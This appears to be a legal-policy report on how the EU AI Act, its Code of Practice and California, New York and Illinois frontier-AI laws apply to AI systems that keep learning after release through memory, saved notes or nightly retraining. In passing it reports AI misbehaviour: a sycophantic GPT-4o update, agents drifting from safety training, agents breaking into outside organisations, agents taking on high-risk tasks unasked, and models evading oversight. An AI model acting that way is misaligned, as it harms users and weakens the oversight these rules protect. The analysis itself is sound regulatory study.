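Some biometric systems, such as those for identifying faces, go through a much stricter procedure and need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. The provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, whether it planned the change or discovered it. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only an addition to its certificate. The duty to report discovered changes is especially useful for systems that learn by themselves.

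Certificates from notified bodies also expire, after at most four years for systems on the Act's list and five for AI in regulated products, and renewal requires a reassessment. A self-assessed recruitment tool has no certificate to renew. If it always stays inside its envelope, the provider may never have to repeat the full assessment, but must still monitor the system.

### Many small changes

Small changes can add up under the AI Act too. Suppose that at the first assessment, the tool shortlists older applicants at 95% of the rate for younger ones, and that each monthly retraining lowers this ratio by 1% of its value. After 18 months, the ratio is about 79% (0.95 × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.79).

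As with the companies' triggers, whether anyone notices the cumulative change depends on the baseline. The eighteenth version would breach a declared minimum of 80%, but not a limit on the change in each update. Article 3(23) supports a fixed minimum because its definition refers to the initial conformity assessment, not the previous version. But it does not require anyone to add up the changes on a particular date.

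CERRE suggests a "backstop" of periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates had together become a substantial modification. It presents this as an option for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees much of the Act, and says officials should weigh it against the extra work for companies. Its main recommendation is that routine changes should normally stay outside the rule, because companies that fear a new assessment might stop improving their systems. This would suit the companies among its members, but the concern is fair, since an update that reduces bias should not be harder to release than one that does nothing. Scheduled checks against the original results would address both the accumulation of small changes and the disincentive to improve systems. They would require little extra work, because a provider that tests each version already has most of the data.

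### Linked systems

A system can also behave differently without changing. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest an anaesthetic dose. After the operation, System C monitors patients for deterioration and uses more sensitive alarms for those System A rated as high-risk. System D uses System C's results to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

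System A's vendor then recalibrates its model on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor planned this update in advance, so it is unlikely to be a substantial modification. But the other vendors tested their systems with the old risk scores. If the new version gives some elderly patients lower scores, System C will set less sensitive alarms for them, even though nobody has modified it, and may miss a patient whose condition is getting worse.

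Continual learning would make this more common. If System A learned every night, its scores would keep shifting, and the other vendors might not know. The same could happen when several agents share a memory store, since one agent's notes can act as instructions to another. The rule on substantial modification applies to one system at a time, so CERRE sees no obvious way to locate the modification or decide who is responsible for it. A hospital could reduce the risk by asking System A's vendor to report changes in the distribution of the system's scores, even when accuracy improves.

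### Assistants without an assessed baseline

This rule mostly does not cover the best-known learning systems. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are not high-risk just because someone could use them for a high-risk purpose, and a system that has never had a conformity assessment has no baseline for judging a modification. Different duties apply to the general-purpose models inside these assistants.

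These assistants can still end up doing high-risk work. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience systematically. At some point this use becomes candidate evaluation, even though nobody decided to buy a recruitment system. CERRE says it is unclear when such use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to trigger the Act's requirements. It also warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems.

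Memory makes the shift easier. An assistant that remembers how a manager compared the last thirty candidates can compare the next thirty the same way with less instruction. It then behaves more like a recruitment tool, while its provider's documents still describe a general assistant.

Agents may also start doing high-risk work on their own. If a company asks an agent to "sort out the staffing problem in the Leeds office", the agent might rank employees as one step in the task. The Act's rule for a change of purpose is written for cases where a person decides to use the system in a new way. CERRE considers this rule poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

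### When the duties begin

The high-risk requirements have not yet taken effect. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 for systems on its list of sensitive uses and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. According to the regulation, the technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements needed to apply the requirements were late.

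The delay also matters for systems already in use. Under Article 111, a high-risk system released before the new date is covered only if its design later undergoes "significant changes". Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Recital 177 treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but this equivalence is hard to apply to a learning system. A tool released in November 2027 would have had no conformity assessment, so its provider could not have declared planned changes in one. It is unclear whether a year of nightly retraining would count as a change in the tool's design. If not, a company could avoid the requirements for years by releasing its system early and letting it learn.

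Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE listed them as forthcoming in June, but there was no sign of them by early December 2026. The Commission did publish related draft guidelines in May, more than three months late, but they deal only with whether a system is high-risk, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026).

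CERRE recommends that the missing guidelines include criteria such as new functions that increase risk, significant changes in performance, and significant effects on bias or robustness. It also wants lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, like those the EU already has for medical-device software. For learning systems, the most useful addition would be a few complete examples of an acceptable envelope, including its limits, tests and baseline. Providers of recruitment tools have about a year left to write their own envelopes.

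## The EU's rules for general-purpose models after release

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems, whatever people use them for. So the company that makes an AI assistant has duties for the underlying model even if the assistant falls outside the high-risk rules. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and last as long as the model is on the market, which suits continual learning better than a one-time assessment. But many of the duties take effect only when the provider knows that something has changed.

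### Duties for the most capable models

All providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. In the Act, systemic risk means dangers that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely, such as threats to public health, security or fundamental rights. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication).

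Article 55(1) gives the providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from developing, marketing or using it;
- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

None of these duties depends on a new release, and the second one covers risks that arise from use. Recital 114 adds that providers should assess and reduce systemic risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. A provider therefore needs to know when one model's lifecycle ends and another's begins.

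### One model for its whole life

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle very broadly. Under paragraph 23, the lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run and includes anything the provider does to the model after that, before or after release. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes the result of such later development as "never a new model".

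In Case C, a provider could retrain a model every night for ten years and it would still count as one model, whereas the companies' frameworks leave open whether each updated version counts as new. The provider doesn't have to treat every update as a release, but its duties continue beyond the version it tested. Paragraph 24 describes those duties as ongoing measures, combined with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

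Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and paragraph 109 applies this deadline to the models' entire lifecycle. A drawback of the broad definition is that a company that released a model in July 2025 and has retrained it every night since could use the 2027 deadline, however much the model has changed.

The guidelines show how the European Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

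### When another company does the training

The Commission applies a different test when someone other than the provider changes a model. Under paragraph 62, this "downstream modifier" becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Paragraph 63's indicator for this is whether the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, the amount of computation used to train it. If the original model had systemic risk, a modifier who becomes a provider also takes on the duties in Article 55.

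For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, paragraph 132 gives this estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so it makes sense to count only the active ones.

Suppose a company takes over a model with 200 billion active parameters and trains it every night on a billion tokens of user interactions. Each night costs

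6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations.

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, which the company would reach after about 8,300 nights, or 23 years. To reach it within a year, it would have to train on about 23 billion tokens a night. The guidelines don't specify whether nightly runs add up to a single modification. If each run counts separately, the company would never reach the threshold.

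Paragraph 64 sets a substitute threshold for modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original compute. It is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, which the same company would reach in under eight years, and one third of 10²³ for other models. The lower threshold can produce odd results. For example, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that knew this figure and trained the finished model on a billion more tokens a night would become a provider after almost 14 years. If it could not know or estimate the figure, it would become one after about six months.

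Saving a note to memory adds nothing to the compute count, because it involves no training. Paragraph 119 has a broad rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but saved notes improve the system rather than the model, and the recital behind the rule refers to activities "prior to deployment". The gain that Mirtaheri and colleagues measured from stored attempts would therefore count as zero under the one-third rule.

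Compute is also a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. The small models that Shao and colleagues studied lost some of their safety over only 200 training steps. The European Commission chose the threshold because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. It concedes in paragraph 67 that few modifications may reach the threshold today. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare most companies that fine-tune models. That aim is reasonable, since a small firm that adapts a model to legal work should not have to assess the risk of biological weapons, but the Commission did not design the rule to detect drift.

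In Case D, it may be unclear who is modifying the model. According to footnote 12, an important factor may be who controls the weights, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service. If the provider keeps the weights, it can count as the modifier, and each customer's version is then part of the original model's lifecycle. If the customer downloads open weights and trains them on its own machines, the customer is a downstream modifier. A customer training on 10 million tokens a night would take about 2,300 years to become a provider of the large model in the example.

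### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short, and the detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its Safety and Security chapter sets out ten commitments on systemic risk. Providers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

Google and OpenAI agreed to sign the Code and Meta refused, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a company signs. Under paragraph 95 of the guidelines, companies outside the Code must show in other ways that they comply. They may also face more requests for information, including about modifications over a model's lifecycle.

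Measure 1.2 of the Code sets up two levels of assessment. Throughout a model's life, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose. The trigger points can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computation a model uses when answering, or its affordances, meaning what its tools and setting allow it to do. A company could schedule a test for every month of use or every 30 billion tokens of new training. It doesn't have to choose triggers that suit a learning system, but it must justify its choice in a document that the EU's AI Office can read.

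The full process takes much more work. A signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again. It does this before a model first goes on the market and again whenever Measure 7.6 requires it, and it can reuse parts of the earlier assessment that are still valid.

### When a Model Report needs an update

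Before release, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an update if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances, such as through further training or new tools;
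- a material change in how people use the model or in the systems that contain it;
- a serious incident or near miss;
- the occurrence of a condition that the report itself listed as a reason to reconsider, under Measure 7.2(2).

This list is wider than most of the companies' own triggers. It covers conduct as well as skill, and it includes use and integration, so it can apply when the weights stay the same. The baseline is also sensible. Signatories compare the present situation with the justification in their last report, so many small changes can add up to a material one.

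The deadline for the assessment depends on how the model changed. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory that deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update must finish the full assessment before the changed model reaches the market. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for the update. A nightly retraining run is a deliberate change. An agent's growing collection of notes probably is not, because the provider did nothing on the day the notes became dangerous.

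The strict deadline creates a problem for Case C. Under Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and a nightly process would produce about 28 new versions in that time. Once the total change becomes material, the provider would have to hold back further updates until it finished the assessment.

A provider could avoid this by planning ahead. Measure 4.1 already requires a safety margin that allows for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", for tests that underestimate the model and for protections that stop working. Measure 7.3(4) requires the Model Report to outline how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months. If the report justified a margin large enough for six months of nightly training, updates within it would not undermine the justification. This would be similar to the planned changes that the Act allows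 for high-risk systems. But the Code sets no minimum size for the margin, and signatories don't need the AI Office's approval for it.

### The six-month rule

Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for each of their most capable models. Under Measure 1.2, each update involves the full assessment process. The rule has three exceptions, each of which interacts differently with continual learning.

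One exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. Unlike OpenAI's framework, the Code does not limit this to material changes. Read literally, the exception would almost never apply in Case C, because some score always changes. In Cases A and B, a provider could argue that the model itself is unchanged. This argument is stronger if only the contents of an existing memory tool have grown than if the provider has added the tool since the last report, because access to a new tool is a change in affordances.

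Another exception applies if the company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month. Nightly retraining should not qualify, because the Act defines placing on the market as making a model available for the first time, and the guidelines treat the retrained version as the same model.

The last exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Under Appendix 2.2, the signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise, or know of any difference between the models that could materially increase it. The model must also score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluators for that risk either.

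This could become a loophole if providers were able to use each night's version as the reference for the next. Appendix 2.1 mostly prevents that by requiring that a reference model has gone through the full process and that the AI Office has its Model Report. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without meeting either requirement, as long as there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A provider that retrains nightly therefore has to measure the total change since a properly assessed version, although it could sometimes use an old and less thoroughly tested model instead.

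The benchmarks are the weaker part of the test. They are meant to be quick, and a company might run them on a model with an empty memory. A coding agent that refuses fewer harmful requests after three rounds of practice could still match its release-day scores. The provider would then fail the test only if it knew about the difference.

### Tests with tools, scaffolding and memory

According to recital (b), the Safety and Security chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but signatories are to consider the system around the model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Appendix 3.2 applies this to testing by requiring evaluations to match the expected conditions of use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Signatories work out these conditions from the products they plan or are considering, and from how others use similar models.

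If a company sells an assistant with memory, memory is part of its expected use, and a test without memory does not match that use. This is the strongest basis in EU law for testing general assistants with memory switched on. It would also be reasonable to test with a realistic amount of stored material, because an empty memory only represents a user's first day. The Code does not spell this out, but Recital (i) supports the reading because it calls for interpreting the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

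The Code also treats the ability to learn as a possible source of risk. Appendix 1.3.1 lists "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks", along with a model's ability to improve itself or modify the environment it runs in. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on how EU law applies to agents, cites adaptive learning as one point where the Code matches the problems that agents raise. A signatory has to consider this ability when it identifies risks before release. It could then measure how quickly a system improves with experience to help set the safety margin.

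The Code's systemic risks are broader than the extreme harms in most company frameworks. Four are mandatory: biological, chemical and similar weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.4's description of manipulation mentions personalised targeting and long conversations, both of which memory makes easier. Public mental health is one of the examples that signatories must draw on when they look for other risks. An update like the flattering version of GPT-4o could plausibly qualify as a systemic risk, given how many people used it. An assistant whose memory led it to encourage one person's bad business plan would not, unless the same thing happened to a great many users.

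### The four cases under the EU's model rules

The table assumes that the provider has signed the Code and that the model has systemic risk.

| Case | How the rules treat it | What prompts a new assessment | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: assistant with memory | Same model, used with an added tool | Adding memory, if this materially changes use or affordances; a six-monthly report for top models | Provider may treat growing memories as no change |
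| B: agent with notes and scripts | Same model, with more scaffolding | A material change in capability, conduct or use | Full assessment only after the provider becomes aware |
| C: nightly retraining | One model for its whole life | Material total change, with the assessment finished before release; a six-monthly report for top models | Provider chooses the margin and decides what is material |
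| D: weights for each customer | Versions of one model if the provider controls the weights; otherwise the customer's modification | Same as Case C, for the versions that together create the risk | A customer in control of the weights almost never reaches one third |

In Case D, a provider need not report on every customer because of how the Code's glossary defines "model". The term generally covers the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones, those with the fewest protections and those in wide use. An unusual version that serves one company might be none of these. The list is not exhaustive, though, so the provider should still include such a version if it knows that it is dangerous.

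Case C fits both the EU's model rules and its high-risk rules best, because the provider must assess a material change before anyone can use it. Case B fits the model rules worst because the provider may not know what an agent has learned inside a customer's company, even though the Code's wording is broad enough to cover this case.

### Who has to notice the change

Much of the Code depends on what the provider knows. A signatory must make an update when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification no longer holds, and the time limit runs from when it becomes aware of this. The similarly-safe test depends on known differences and foreseeable risks. Learning from ordinary use involves no major deployment decision, such as releasing a model or significantly updating it, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the full process as one for such decisions.

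The Code requires a provider to keep monitoring a model after release, including inside the provider's own products, and to run the lighter evaluations. A company that never tested its agents with a full memory would therefore have trouble claiming that it could not have known about the risks. Measure 8.1 also requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives this measure the most attention because it needs the most clarification. A company is presumed to meet the measure if it satisfies four conditions. One is that the executive who supports and monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. This independence matters for systems that learn after release because the people who run nightly training have a reason to see each update as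 minor.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that continual learning could further undermine rules that apply to models. A model that was safe at release could drift because users poison its data or because it accidentally loses its safety training. The paper suggests monitoring after release as a possible remedy. The EU's rules already include such monitoring, and their lifecycle approach answers part of the warning because a provider's duties continue when the model changes. The remaining weakness is in how providers detect changes. Only the six-month rule prompts a full assessment without anyone having to notice something first. It covers only a company's most capable models and relies on the company to be honest about whether an exception applies.

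### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, gain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In October, Euronews reported that the Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are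 used (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

Monitoring is the subject closest to continual learning, since Cases A and B depend on it most. The Office could also test a model itself, with a memory full of realistic notes, but it has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With much less work, the Office could send each company a written request to find out which trigger points it has chosen, whether its tests included stored experience, and how much the model has changed since its last full assessment.

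## US state laws and capability stored outside the model

California, New York and Illinois have laws for the developers of the largest AI models, though Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois). The three laws share most of their wording, and each requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. None mentions memory, saved skills or learning after release.

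### Who the laws cover and what they require

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it has applied since January 1, 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as cumulative compute.

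A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has further duties.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original Act applied only to models above 10²⁶ operations that had cost more than $100 million in compute. The amendment replaced this with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a date that Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section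 1424* still showed in November.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Now Public Act 104-0538, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an audit until January 1, 2028. The law firm considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers will offer their models in these states as well as in the rest of the country.

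All three laws require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also use the report to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the kind of document that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for California.

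Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without human supervision, or a model evading control.

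| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Transparency report | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
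| Framework | Review at least yearly | Same, but must describe practices "in detail" | Review at least yearly |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
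| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The developer decides what counts as substantial

None of the laws defines a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. They don't specify how much change is substantial, or which earlier version a developer should compare the current one with. Instead, SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". This clause, which New York and Illinois copied, fits the general approach of SB 53. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans.

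This approach has some advantages. A developer knows better than a legislature which changes to its models matter, and a published test lets outsiders compare companies. The test is also binding, because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, argued that the law prevents developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grows.

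But the penalty also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one company promises a new report whenever a model's score on hacking tests rises five points above the last reported version, and another promises one whenever it judges a change to be significant. Failing to report a change could clearly break the first promise but almost never the second. New York's requirement to describe the test in detail may make the vaguer promise harder to defend. The penalty is also a weak deterrent, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

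The framework OpenAI published for California in May 2026 does not use the phrase "substantially modified". The closest passage is a list of reasons to update a model's report, which covers only models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI could argue that the list describes its approach well enough, and the restriction to those models may make little difference because the company also offers its models in Europe.

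Smaller frontier developers, such as a well-funded start-up with little revenue, don't need a framework. They must still publish a basic report on a substantially modified model, but they don't have to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

The transparency reports also do not require new tests. A large developer summarises the assessments it carried out under its framework, so if the framework requires no testing after a modification, the report may contain little about the change. The developer's own framework therefore determines what triggers a reassessment.

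Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to review its compliance, including whether it published the required reports. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An auditor could find that a developer ignored its own test for substantial modification, but would have little basis for reporting a violation if the developer followed a weak test.

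### Can an agent gain dangerous skills without a report?

Case B, an agent that saves notes and scripts for months, is the hardest case for these laws. Developers must publish a report when they release a model, and the laws define a frontier model by the computation used to train it. Notes, scripts and new tools can make an agent more capable without further training. An agent could therefore learn to do something dangerous that it could not do at release, and its developer would not have to publish a new report.

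The 10²⁶ threshold determines which models the laws cover. Once a model is covered, using more compute does not trigger a report, and the laws set no compute threshold for a substantial modification. A developer could change a model greatly with very little compute and still have to report it. The argument is right that saving notes uses no training compute, but that does not settle Case B, which depends on whether a growing memory store can turn an agent's model into a substantially modified version.

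The compute threshold matters more for models below it. *Learning on the Job* found that a memory store built by one model can make a weaker model more capable. If someone copied a skill store from a frontier agent to a smaller model that no state law covers, the smaller model could gain some of the agent's skills, and none of the three laws would require anyone to report it.

#### The wording of the laws

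Some of the wording in the California and New York laws supports treating an agent's saved notes as a modification. Both define an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and an agent together with its memory fits that description. Neither law limits "substantially modified" to changes in the weights. Lawmakers could have limited the reporting duty that way, since the laws' definition of a critical safety incident refers specifically to unauthorized modification of "the model weights". California's SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

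Other wording points the other way, and I think it is stronger.

 

A frontier model is something a developer has trained, and an agent's stored notes are not trained. The laws also treat other software as separate from the model. Under all three, deploying a model includes making it available for "combination with other software", and a memory store fits most naturally into that category. The modifications that count towards the compute total are those "the developer applies", whereas an agent's notes build up while a customer uses it. Illinois does not define an AI model as a system, so the broader reading, which counts stored notes as part of the model, has even less support there. A court would also probably hesitate to penalize a developer for missing a duty that the text does not clearly state.

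#### The bill that came before SB 53

California lawmakers had considered broader wording in SB 1047, a stricter bill that they passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. In June 2024, the bill defined a "post-training modification" as any change to a model's capabilities, according to the committee's analysis (*SB 1047*, 2024). Its examples included "providing the model with access to tools or data" and integrating the model into other software. Adding a memory store would almost certainly have qualified.

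That version required a developer's safeguards to cover modified copies of a model as well as the original. The developer also had to certify its compliance every year for as long as it controlled copies in use or the model stayed available. Even these rules might not have required a new assessment each time an agent saved a note, but the yearly certification would have given the developer a fixed date to consider what had changed.

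SB 53 contains neither the definition nor the certification. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor" in September 2025. The missing definition supports the view that saved notes are not a modification, but not conclusively. SB 53 was a separate bill, and legislators may have dropped the definition along with the rest of SB 1047's requirements without thinking about memory.

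### Where the laws reach a system in use

Other duties in these laws cover more than a model's release. Catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If an agent used its saved scripts to attack a power grid, the model would have contributed materially, so the definition would cover the risk.

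A large developer's framework must therefore describe how the developer assesses and reduces risks of this kind, including those that come from use. This gives the developer a good reason to test agents with a realistic store of notes. But the laws don't require that test or set a date for it, and they have no equivalent of the EU code's rule that tests should match the expected conditions of use.

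The laws go furthest when a developer uses its own models internally. The developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not it has a new model.

Suppose a large developer releases a coding agent in February 2027 and publishes a transparency report that satisfies all three states' laws. Over the following months, customers' agents save thousands of scripts, and some become much better at finding security flaws. Engineers at the company use the agent too, so the developer's quarterly summaries could mention the improvement if anyone has assessed it. Those summaries are confidential and cover only internal use. The developer must review its written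 framework within a year, but the review does not require new tests of the agent. Unless the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, none of the laws clearly requires it to publish anything about what customers' agents have learned.

The same agent can therefore get more scrutiny when its developer uses it than when a customer does, even though the developer probably has more staff who would notice a problem.

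All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could break this rule if it knew its agent had become able to find serious security flaws but kept assuring customers that the agent could not. Saying nothing probably would not break the rule, because the laws don't expressly require a developer to correct a report that was accurate when published. Their separate duties to report serious incidents apply only once something has gone wrong.

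### Memory, nightly training and customers' own weights

The laws have little effect in Case A, the chat assistant with memory. Adding memory does not create a new model, and the problems it causes, such as excessive agreement with the user, fall outside the laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

Case C fits these laws better. A provider that retrains its model every night releases a modified version every morning, so every release could trigger a report. Whether it does depends on the test in the provider's framework, especially which earlier version it uses as the baseline. The laws allow a provider to compare each version only with the previous night's, so a series of small gains may never count as a substantial modification. The provider would have to describe this test publicly, however. A report is due no later than the release, so the provider would have to measure the total change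 before each morning's update.

Nightly training would rarely bring a smaller model within the laws, even though the compute counts towards the threshold. In the earlier example, the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and each night's training about 1.2 × 10²¹. That model would reach the threshold after

(10²⁶ − 3 × 10²⁵) / (1.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 58,000 nights,

or about 160 years.

In Case D, where each customer has separate weights, the result depends on who does the training. If the developer keeps the weights and adjusts them for a customer, it makes a modified model available to "a third party", which the laws define as deployment. The laws set no minimum number of customers, so read literally, they would require a public report for a substantial modification made for a single law firm. However, the developer could write a test that excludes most customer versions.

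If the customer instead downloads open weights and trains them on its own machines, probably nobody has to report. The original developer has not released the customer's version. The California and New York laws define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the customer has used only a tiny fraction of that amount. Counting the original training run towards the customer's total would make a frontier developer of any small company that fine-tuned a large open model, which is hard to reconcile with the laws' aim of sparing such companies. Someone could still argue for counting it, because the laws include the original run when they measure a model's compute.

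### The case for regulating models

There are good reasons to base these laws on models and training compute. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, so it knows early whether it will have duties. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to consider this kind of advance notice when it reviews the law's main definitions, along with how simple the definitions are to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result. A threshold based on what an agent has learned would do badly on all three criteria, because nobody would know in advance which agents would reach it, measuring their skills would be expensive, and outsiders would need access to customers' private files to verify the result.

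The approach also protects small companies that build on other people's models. A start-up that rents a model from a large developer to sell a legal assistant with memory has not trained a frontier model, so it has no duties under these laws. That could change if memory counted as part of the model. A stated aim in SB 53's findings is to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and Anthropic praised the law for this.

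Regulating the strongest models may also address most of the danger. An agent's notes are useful only if its model can act on them, and a developer that leaves a wide safety margin at release has already allowed for some learning. Lawmakers also acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models could pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation might then be necessary.

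These arguments strongly support using compute and revenue to decide which companies have duties, but they give less support for making a covered company's reports depend only on model releases. A large developer already has a framework, testing staff and access to agents that its own engineers have used for months. Testing some of those agents with their saved notes would add to its costs but would not affect the start-up with the legal assistant.

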